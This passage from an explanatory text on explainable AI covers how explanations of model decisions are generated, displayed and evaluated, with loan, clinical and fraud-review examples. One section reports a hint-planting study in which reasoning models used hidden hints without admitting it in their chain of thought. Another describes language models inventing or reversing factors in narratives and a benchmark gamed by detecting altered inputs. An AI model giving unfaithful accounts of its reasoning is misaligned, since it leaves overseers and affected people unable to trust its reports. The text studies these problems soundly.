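| A program fills in a template from feature attributions | The program copies names and values directly | The standard phrase doesn't fit the case |
| A model learns from reasons that experts supplied | Experts gave those reasons for similar cases | The expert's reason isn't the model's |
| A language model rewrites feature attributions as a narrative | The figures in its instructions | It omits, alters or invents factors |
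| A language model gives reasons for its own answer | Nothing that a reader can rely on | The reasons leave out what decided the answer |

### Filling in a template

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Compared with people who only just qualified, you lost the most points on ___." For our refused applicant, a program finds the largest loss in the table of contributions and fills the gap with "late payments (2)". The name and the number can be wrong only if the table is wrong.

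A fixed phrase can still be false. Suppose a lender's phrase for income is "income too low", but its model also deducts points for very high incomes because they are often irregular. The lender could then tell a high earner that her income is too low. It needs separate phrases for low and high incomes, or it should print the applicant's income so that she can see the problem.

Templates are stiff, but people may prefer even simple text to a chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested two attribution methods, Occlusion-1 and SHAP, on members of the public and medical students. The participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. After the researchers controlled for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, so the preference apparently had more to do with the text than with the method.

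### Learning the experts' reasons

A researcher can also ask experts for their reasons and train a model to predict them. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, proposed this at IBM. A lender could do it as follows:

1. Loan officers label each past application with a decision and a reason, such as "refuse: late payments" or "refuse: debt".
2. An engineer treats each pair as a single category and trains an ordinary classifier on them.
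3. For a new applicant, the classifier returns one pair, and the software displays the decision and the reason.

The reasons are in the officers' own vocabulary, even if the model's input features mean nothing to anyone. One of IBM's data sets describes each of 476 molecules by about 5,000 chemical measurements, and the model has to predict how pleasant each molecule smells. The researchers used people's ratings of qualities such as "sour", "musky" and "burnt" as the reasons.

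In symbols, the model estimates

*p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)*

where *x* is the case, *y* the decision and *e* the reason. The last term is the probability that an expert would give a certain reason for this decision in this case. It doesn't depend on how the model reached the decision, and Codella and colleagues say openly that they aren't trying to probe the model's reasoning. They want to reproduce the reasoning of a human expert.

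They see an advantage in being able to score a predicted reason like any other prediction, by comparing it with the expert's. But that score measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness. If officers used to write "debt" when they had refused people for less respectable reasons, a model that also wrote "debt" would get a perfect score. We can't learn much about real reasons from the IBM tests either, because the researchers had to use existing data as a substitute. For skin cancer, their "reasons" were groups of similar-looking images that a non-expert had sorted.

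### Rewriting the numbers as a narrative

A language model can instead start from the attributions. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe a system that works like this:

1. A program calculates SHAP contributions, keeps the largest, and lists the name, value and contribution of each feature.
2. It adds a note on what the model predicts and a few sample texts in the style the organisation wants.
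3. A language model, the "Narrator", writes the text.
4. A second language model, the "Grader", compares the text with the list and scores its accuracy, completeness and style. An ordinary formula scores its length.
5. If the total score is too low, the system can show the user a chart instead.

Compared with people who only just passed, our refused applicant has −16 points for late payments, −2 for debt and +2 for time in the job on the list. A correct narrative would be: "Compared with applicants who only just qualified, you lost 16 points for your two late payments and 2 for your debt ratio of 45%, and gained 2 for your two years in your current job."

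The following version contains four errors, although it reads better than the correct one: "Your three late payments and your short time in your job lowered your score, because they suggest that you struggle to keep commitments."

| Faulty version | Model's figures | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Three late payments | Two | Altered value |
| Time in the job lowered the score | It raised the score by 2 points | Reversed direction |
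| No mention of debt | Debt lowered the score by 2 points | Omission |
| She struggles to keep commitments | Not a feature | Invention |

A checker needs to look for each kind of error separately. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical narratives covered 94.2% of the total weight of the SHAP contributions, which is a useful measure of omissions. But the faulty loan narrative also covers 90%, because it mentions the features responsible for 18 of the 20 points, counted regardless of sign.

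### Plausible falsehoods

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how often such errors occur. The study covered 400 people whom models had classified unfavourably, 100 each from data on credit, employment, school performance and law-school admission. Five language models wrote a narrative for each person from the three largest SHAP contributions. Another language model then extracted the narratives' claims, and the researchers compared them with the true figures. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

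| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The better models are accurate but still make some mistakes. On the credit data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.0% of directions right, or about six wrong directions in 100 letters with three factors each. A lender that picks a small model to save money would send out far more errors.

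In 86% of the cases where the direction was wrong, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors *plausible falsehoods*. In the credit data, for example, having no current account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" counted in applicants' favour, but GPT-4o mini never described any of these effects correctly.

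These mistakes matter especially to a decision-maker because they hide surprises that would make her question the recommendation. An officer who reads that a lack of savings counted against an applicant will see nothing odd. If she read that it had actually counted in the applicant's favor, she would want to know why, and she might discover a fault like the one in the pneumonia model.

Sometimes none of the figures sounded like a reason for the decision. For a third of the students, the three largest contributions all favoured passing, and two of the language models described strengths as risks. Their explanations to students who had never failed a class stated that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini's explanations to employees who had received outside job offers stated that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence.

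The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the language model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the model wouldn't fix this, since the errors came from the experience figures.

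Hiding such information did fix other problems. When GPT-4o mini could see students' health, it mentioned health to 27.9% of those in poor health and 1.8% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it said that health affected the outcome, although it had been told that the predictive model hadn't used health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law applicants that their race or gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. Because the texts had a word limit, those with this disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

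*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example of a credit narrative that was mostly wrong. It said that the borrower's age, income and plan to start a venture raised the risk, when all three had lowered it. Only its claim about home ownership was right, and it left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk most. A loan officer who received this narrative would have had almost no accurate reasons to give, though this is one case from one system.

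### Checking the text before anyone reads it

Explingo's Grader was meant to catch errors like these. It agreed with human judgments of accuracy on 48 of 50 test narratives. But Zytek and colleagues had revised its instructions until agreement on those same narratives reached at least 95%, so it will probably agree less often on new ones.

Their experiments also showed a trade-off between style and accuracy. Without sample texts, the Narrator got full marks for accuracy, but its writing was wordy. With one handwritten sample, its style improved, but its average accuracy score fell to 82% of the maximum. Adding three samples that the Grader had approved raised accuracy to 95%.

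Some narratives lost marks because of errors by the Grader. It rejected a correct narrative that said a lack of odour and broad gills made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that this reflected the language model's caution about a dangerous subject. The Grader may also have rejected the narrative because the effects it described seemed implausible, even though they were correct. If so, a Grader could share the Narrator's biases and approve false narratives that sound plausible.

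A safer design uses a language model only to read the text, and an ordinary program to check it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. If they don't match, the Narrator, the model that writes the narrative, receives a list of the features with errors and writes a new version. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced unfaithful narratives from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

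He and Martens expected detailed instructions on how to fix each error to work better, but nine narratives remained unfaithful with those instructions. They also added another language model to suggest ways to make the text flow, but this made the order of the factors less accurate on four of the five data sets.

The result is encouraging, but the starting narratives were deliberately poor (the worst of four batches), and the same kind of check both guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors. The check also accepts a vague description in place of a number, so "your many late payments" would pass even if the applicant had only two.

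More importantly, these checks don't cover the explanations that join the factors together. In the faulty loan narrative, a program can catch "three late payments", but it has no figure to compare with "you struggle to keep commitments". He and Martens tried to judge such additions by measuring how predictable the text is to a language model, but found the measure uninformative. Without these additions, a narrative is just a filled-in template. Until someone can check them, a lender should tell the language model to leave them out, or have an expert write an approved sentence for each feature explaining why it matters.

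### What a clinical explanation does to acceptance

Doctors respond to an explanation in clinical terms. In *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations Reveals Effects on Clinical Decision Behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) gave 63 surgeons and physicians six cases involving blood products for surgery. The participants made a decision, saw the system's advice, and could then change their minds. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation.

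The researchers measured acceptance by the *weight of advice*,

*(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)*

which is 0 if a doctor ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. A doctor who first orders four units of blood, sees advice to order two, and settles on three has a weight of 0.5. The averages were 0.50 for the result alone, 0.61 with the SHAP plot and 0.73 with the clinical explanation as well. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings were also highest with the clinical explanation.

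This is good evidence that clinical wording persuades doctors, but a doctor who follows wrong advice also gets a weight of 1. So the experiment doesn't show that the explanation improved the doctors' decisions, or that the doctors could have defended them. Surveys have the same limitation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports a language model wrote from SHAP values increased their trust, but they weren't asked to find errors in the reports.

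Persuasive text is a danger when the recommendation is wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which explanations from language models raised people's confidence even when the diagnosis was incorrect. Participants often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. Vague reasons are harder to contradict, and they are also the least useful to the person affected by the decision.

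### When a language model explains its own answer

In the systems above, a separate model made the prediction, so the text could be checked against a table of figures. But when a caseworker asks a language model whether to investigate a claim and why, the same model produces both the answer and the reasons. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes free-text explanations of an answer from *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

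A chain of thought seems more trustworthy because it comes first, and the model can use it to work out the answer. But the model can also use anything else in its input without mentioning it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another answer, such as hidden data that marks C as correct.
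3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C. Since answers can also change by chance, they have to allow for some switches that the hint didn't cause.
4. They read the reasoning and count how often it admits to using the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports the best-known results. When the models used a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so a long, careful-looking argument is not evidence of honesty.

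Both models are old, and their percentages can't be applied to current systems. An agency can run the same test on its own system, for example by adding the note "A colleague thinks this claim is suspicious" to past files that the model had cleared. If the model then recommends an investigation and cites only the claimant's two different addresses, a caseworker who repeated that explanation would be giving a reason that wasn't enough before the note was added.

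This test can show that a model's reasons are unfaithful, but not that they are generally faithful. A model that passes may still produce an explanation that mentions a colleague's note but omits the effect of a foreign-sounding name. To test for that, the agency would have to change only the name. Measures of faithfulness also need testing, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for examining how reliable the existing ones are.

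### Reasons that anyone can check

If a caseworker can't rely on a model's account of itself, she can ask it for reasons she can check without trusting it. Three kinds are especially useful:

- **A quotation from the file.** A program can confirm that the words are there, and the caseworker can read the passage around them.
- **A cited rule or guideline.** A doctor can look it up and see if it is current, covers this patient and supports the recommendation.
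- **A calculation.** An officer can divide the applicant's monthly debt payments of $1,800 by her income of $4,000 and get 45% for herself.

Once the decision-maker has checked these reasons against the case, it matters much less how the model produced them. A caseworker who has read the two declarations of income and seen that they don't match can give the mismatch as her own reason. She would be right even if the model had pointed her to the declarations by luck.

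*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that also forms part of Sun's thesis, studied how people use such evidence. The researchers recruited 208 people online and showed each eight factual claims. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

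One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
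| Said the documents informed their decision | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

The explanations made no statistically significant difference to how often participants used the system's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, but they made participants less likely to open all the documents. Overall, participants named the documents as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who trusted the system less tended to use the documents more.

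Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people judge the verdicts. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Participants were also judging general claims, not decisions they would have to answer for. The researchers had told them the documents were reasonably reliable and had removed the names of the sources. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of quality, though a bad source can easily include them.

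Even an exact quotation can mislead without its context, as one explanation in the experiment shows. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The language model judged this false with only 31% certainty, and the explanation listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim. These words are in the document, but the full sentence denies that a professor ever said them. A program that only checked whether the quotation appeared in the document would approve it.

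Even if every reason can be checked and is true, the reasons can also leave out what drove the recommendation. A note about the asthmatic patient's normal oxygen level would be an example. The doctor therefore needs the attribution as well as the evidence.

A payslip and a bank statement can prove that debts take up 45% of an applicant's income, but debt is still not the main reason for the refusal if the lender refused her because of late payments.

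## How the explanation is laid out and when it appears

A loan officer may overlook or misread an accurate reason on her screen, even one backed up by a payslip. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested software that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan. A line of grey text under each suggestion gave the reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Three of the 16 hospital staff in the study never noticed these lines.

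Eye-tracking glasses showed that when the reasons were present, participants spent 24% of their time looking at the suggestions, up from 19%, and 65% looking at the shift plan, down from 73%. They accepted about as many suggestions with the reasons as without them. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that reading the reasons partly replaced checking the plan. Some of this change was inevitable because there was more text to read, but it still supports their advice to put a short reason inside the plan, where a reader also sees the evidence.

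### How many reasons, and in what order

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned warning system. The system uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will suddenly worsen. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction.

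| Explanation | What it showed | Average rank (1 is best) | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | How much each value raised or lowered the risk | 1.26 | Unclear axis and units |
| Counterfactual table | The risk in three what-if scenarios | 2.20 | Too many numbers |
| Rule | Limits for two values that put the risk at 67–100% | 2.53 | Too simple |

Ten participants thought the two-factor rule gave too little information, and one said, "I already knew that." Six misread the what-if scenarios as measurements taken over time. Eight wanted to combine explanations, for example by opening the bar chart first and keeping the what-if table one click away.

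Four reasons may be enough for a refusal letter, but a doctor or loan officer also uses the list to check the recommendation, so she should be able to see the remaining factors.

The participants gave these opinions about one patient, after a short introduction to each format. Ten of them also said that the bar chart matched their clinical experience. We don't know how they would have rated a chart that showed something unexpected, which is when a doctor most needs the chart.

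The reason that contributed most should come first, because readers will probably take the top line as the main reason. Neither study varied the order of the reasons, so they provide no direct evidence for this. When two contributions are so close that another run of the software could reverse them, the display should label them "about equal".

### Units, normal ranges and trends

Several participants in Haas and colleagues' study didn't understand the axis of the SHAP chart until an interviewer explained it. A bar labelled 0.12 means little to a doctor. If the model's output is a probability, the label can instead read "adds 12 percentage points to the risk".

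Participants also asked for normal ranges, which would show whether a value is healthy. A SHAP bar instead compares the patient with a reference group. Of the 173 sets of results in the study's data, 95 came from patients whose heart failure had already worsened. If the designer uses such patients as the reference group, a sodium level can be far outside the normal range but close to the group's average, and its bar will be short. The doctor needs to see both the normal range and the name of the group, or she may take the short bar to mean that the sodium is normal.

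Some cardiologists cared more about changes than about single values. One said an 83% risk conveyed little, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. A screen can easily show earlier values, but the prototype's model had no information about changes over time, so a steep rise could not have affected its output. A doctor who relies on the rise should give it as her own reason.

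### Showing uncertainty

The nurse-scheduling software also forecast how much care a ward would need and how many staff would be absent. In one version, a shaded band around each forecast showed the range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. A note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

On questions about uncertainty, participants often looked at where the band was highest or lowest, when they should have looked at its width. They averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on these questions, on a scale where 1 means picking exactly the right days. They averaged at least 0.94 when they had to find days that needed a staffing change.

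Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.0 out of 7 without the band and 3.9 with it. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but many participants had misread the display. Some who understood it didn't know what to do with it. One participant suggested using it to plan spare staff for days when absences are hard to predict.

Rollwagen and colleagues recommend a plain warning when uncertainty is high, an example of how to read it, and a suggested action. They also cite a skin-cancer study in which people adjusted their reliance on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency. An example of such a frequency is "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases."

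### Experts, trainees and people who must pass the reason on

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work, including six doctors and five bank employees. The systems they used gave everyone the same display. Experienced doctors, however, wanted brief signals that supported or challenged their judgement, while less experienced doctors needed a fuller account that would help them learn to reason through a case.

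Experts may want more data but less commentary, which would reconcile this finding with the cardiologists' dislike of the two-factor rule. An expert can read a bar chart with seven values quickly, but she probably needs much longer to read a paragraph about why each value matters. One radiologist also wanted a warning when the software might perform poorly on a particular scan, for example because of the thickness of the image slices. Six doctors are too few to show how common these preferences are.

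The bank employees had to explain to customers why an automated system had approved or refused their loans. One employee could not explain why the system had approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other. Staff wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what the customer could change, or, as one put it, "Which levers do I need to pull?" They also had few ways to record circumstances that the system missed, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster.

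### Making people think before they see the advice

If an officer opens a file and immediately reads "Refuse: late payments", she may never consider anything else. This can lead to *over-reliance*, which means following a recommendation when it is wrong.

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a case before they can simply accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021):

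- The person commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may change her mind.
- The advice appears only after a delay.
- The advice appears only if the person asks for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredients to replace in order to reduce the carbohydrates. The researchers compared the three designs with two simpler ones that explained the recommendation straight away, and with no AI. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the simpler designs, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more.

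Given the poor ratings, a lender that chooses a screen by asking its officers which one they like could easily pick the one that makes them most likely to follow bad advice. The cardiologists' rankings have the same weakness as a guide to design.

Asking for a judgement first also helps an officer who must give reasons, because she can write them down before she sees the score. The lender then has a record of what she thought without it. The meal experiment didn't test this use.

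### Evidence for and against each option

Miller argues for a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He objects to software that recommends one answer and then defends it. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which helps people examine several possible answers and need not recommend any of them. Using an example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a doctor could assess a patch of skin as follows:

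1. The software filters out unlikely diagnoses and leaves melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch from sun damage).
2. The doctor chooses a diagnosis to examine.
3. The software shows the evidence for and against it.
4. She examines the others if she wishes, and decides.

One way to measure the evidence is

*weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]*

where *h* is a possible diagnosis, *e* is a finding, and *P(e | h)* is the probability of the finding if the diagnosis is right. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a skin-cancer tool that uses this measure.

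Suppose that an irregular border is three times as common in melanomas as in other lesions, and that an even colour is half as common. The border then has a weight of log 3, about 1.1, and the colour a weight of log 0.5, about −0.7. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, the weights add up to 0.4, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by 1.5. A doctor who diagnoses melanoma can then cite the border as a reason and answer a colleague who asks about the even colour.

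Tests of the proposal have had mixed results. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that the approach improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with giving people a recommendation and an explanation. Under-reliance, meaning people's failure to use the model's help when it was right, increased slightly. But in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), decisions didn't improve, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against.

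Even careful attention to the list can lead to mistakes. Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* focused more on the evidence they saw than on their background knowledge. A doctor needs that knowledge to reject misleading evidence, such as the pneumonia model's use of asthma.

### Letting people edit the explanation

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people change a model by rewriting its explanation, a set of yes-or-no rules about income, house prices or heart disease. When a participant changed a rule, such as an age limit, the software updated the model to match. Of the 43 participants, some could only read the rules, some could edit them by hand, and some could also ask the software to improve their edits.

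| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy in predicting the house-price model's output | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Models' average accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People understood the edited models better partly because they had helped write them. The edited models lost accuracy partly because of the experiment's design. To create disagreement, Chen and colleagues gave participants starting rules that came from different data than the model was trained on. On data that matched those rules, the edited models were more accurate than the unedited one.

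A lender can't let each officer rewrite the scorecard, because two applicants with identical files would get different scores. Officers could instead propose changes, and the lender could test them on past loans and adopt the good ones for everybody. Testing matters because, in a study by Chen and colleagues with 14 people, most preferred rules that reflected their own logic to more accurate ones.

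### Guiding people away from unsupported conclusions

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people infer from explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning. All nine could use a chart of each feature's contribution to find the most important features. But four also used it to predict what would happen if a feature changed, which the chart doesn't show.

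Our refused applicant could make the same mistake. Her debt lowered her score by only 2 points compared with people who barely passed, but reducing her ratio to 30% would add 15 points.

Showing several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Participants tended to rely on a favourite and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it didn't challenge participants' first interpretations. The cardiologists' idea of keeping more explanations one click away could fail for the same reason.

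Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot first displays the reason and then provides an explanation that can. They tested this with 316 people online, about half of whom saw a chart of contributions:

| | Chart only | Chart and warnings | Chart, warnings and suitable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
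| Correct answers about what the chart shows | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Recognised what the chart can't show | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

The participants had no access to the chatbot during the test, so they had to remember what they had learned. Answering "cannot tell" to every question would have earned them a good score on the second measure but a poor one on the first. The chatbot groups did spend about six minutes longer on the study. Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the chart's limits.

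### The loan refusal as a screen

These findings suggest a possible screen for our loan officer, though nobody has tested this combination.

The loan officer first sees the application and supporting documents without the score. She selects "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" and types a sentence explaining why. This takes time, and she may dislike it, but it makes her consider the case for herself. The lender should require this step for every application or for a random sample. If the software required it only for applicants with low scores, she would know the score was low whenever she was asked.

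The next page reads "65 points, pass mark 80: refuse", with the reasons directly underneath so that she can't easily miss them:

| Compared with people who only just passed | Applicant | Group average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0.9 | −16 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 43% | −2 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 1.6 | +2 |

The factor that lost the applicant the most points comes first. All three factors fit easily, so the officer also sees the one that helped the applicant. The heading names the reference group, and the last column uses the same points as the scorecard. The officer can compare each value with the average, as a doctor compares a test result with a normal range, but the averages only describe people who narrowly passed.

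A new officer also sees a sentence beside each row about why the lender considers that factor. An experienced officer can hide these sentences.

A warning appears below the table: "We have few repayment records for people who score below 80. One fewer late payment would change the result, so check both before refusing." The officer can act on this immediately, which she couldn't do with a shaded band around the score.

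Another line reads, "These differences don't show how many points the applicant could gain." It links to the three changes that would each bring her to 80. The line belongs next to the table because the nurses and shift planners still misread their display after reading a separate note.

The officer then makes her final decision and can record anything the scorecard missed, such as a flood in the month when both payments were late. If she still refuses because of the score, the reasons in the letter must come from the table, not from the sentence she typed before seeing it.

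## How to test whether a user can state a correct reason

Looking at the loan officer's screen isn't enough to tell whether it will help her give applicants correct reasons. In 2017, the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim divided tests of explanations into three levels. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe this scheme as popular.

| Level | Who takes part | Loan example |
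|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software alters the late payments and reruns the model |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Students predict whether an applicant will pass |
| Application-grounded | Real users doing their real task | Loan officers decide on applications |

Tests with people cost more, and Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations include any.

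### Removing what the explanation names

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the faithfulness tests that can rank explanations in opposite orders, both work by removing part of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text data sets for testing explanations, give a formula for each:

*comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)*

*sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)*

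Here *x* is the whole input, *r* is the part the explanation names, *x \ r* is everything else, and *m* is the model's probability for its original answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure that an insurance claim is fraudulent, and the explanation highlights one sentence. Without that sentence, the probability falls to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is good because it is high. With only that sentence, the probability is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, which is also good because a low value means the sentence was almost enough by itself.

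A *deletion curve* extends the test by removing the most important features step by step and plotting how fast the probability falls. Sun instead counts how often the model's answer changes, so a fall from 90% to 55% wouldn't count.

These tests can distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, numbers inside a neural network that indicate how heavily it drew on each word. The attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence (0.42 against 0.28 for LIME, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for the words ranked highest by attention weight.

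The result also depends on what the engineer puts in place of a removed feature. This table shows how many points our refused applicant would gain or lose if the engineer replaced one of her values:

| Feature replaced | With zero | With the average of people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +30 | **+16** |
| Debt-to-income ratio | **+45** | +2 |
| Years in current job | −10 | −2 |

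An explanation that names debt wins the first test, and one that names late payments wins the second. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem with images. The ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed when they replaced pixels with noise, a single colour or a local average. They also proved that the best method can depend on the replacement even for a linear model. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of repeating its tests with two kinds of replacement. But a lender can't use a deletion test to decide which reference group is right, because the lender has to choose a group to run the test.

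Some tests are also too easy. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods such as SHAP trivially pass a test of whether their contributions add up, because they are designed to make them add up.

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike any the model normally receives. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a detector for film reviews with words missing. Their software returned whatever probability would improve the test score for those reviews, and kept the original predictions and explanations for complete ones. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without this change. A lender is unlikely to do this by accident, but the result shows that a high score can come entirely from the model's behaviour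 on inputs that no applicant would submit.

Other automatic tests measure *robustness*, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and *complexity*, meaning how many features the explanation attributes the recommendation to. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, measured both, along with faithfulness, on 32 data sets. More accurate models didn't always have better explanations, and the quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the data. A lender therefore needs to run such tests on its own applications rather than rely on a good result from elsewhere.

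Even then, the scores don't measure what the officers understand. In an experiment with fraud analysts, scores of this kind did not predict which explanations were useful.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands why a model produces its outputs should be able to predict some of them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this in two ways. In *forward simulation*, people see a new case and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case with its output and predict the output after a given change to the case. For example, the lender could tell an officer that our applicant failed and ask whether the applicant would pass with one late payment instead of two.

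People can pass a poorly designed version of this test without understanding anything. If the explanation on the screen reads "probability of refusal: 94%", they can predict a refusal just by reading it. Hase and Bansal therefore used new cases for the forward test and altered ones for the counterfactual test. They included as many wrong model outputs as correct ones, so that people couldn't succeed by working out the true answer. They also required an answer to every question and measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations.

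Hase and Bansal had 32 undergraduates try five kinds of explanation for two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. With the income model, people started at about 71% accuracy and gained 11 points from LIME. In the counterfactual tests, they started at 63% and gained 10 points from explanations that showed a similar past case. None of the other gains was statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, one of the two significant gains could easily be due to chance. In the forward test, people also studied the same 16 examples a second time, which may have helped them even without explanations.

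A person can know a correct reason and still fail a test that asks them to predict the model's output on a changed input. In one example, the model classified a review as positive, and an explanation gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that classification. Participants then had to predict the output for a version of the review with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave them no basis for a prediction.

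A user can also predict a model's output without being able to state a correct reason for it. A doctor who has noticed that the pneumonia model gives asthmatics low scores can predict those scores very well and still believe that asthma is a good reason to send a patient home. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) distinguishes functional understanding, which is enough to operate a system, from structural understanding of how it works. It tests functional understanding because that is easier to measure. An officer who has to answer an applicant's questions needs some of both.

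Other tests of understanding are less like an officer's job. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to use the classifiers' explanations to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers that had made the same decisions about five pictures. That skill could help someone choose a model, but an officer has to explain the model her employer has already chosen.

### Scoring the decision

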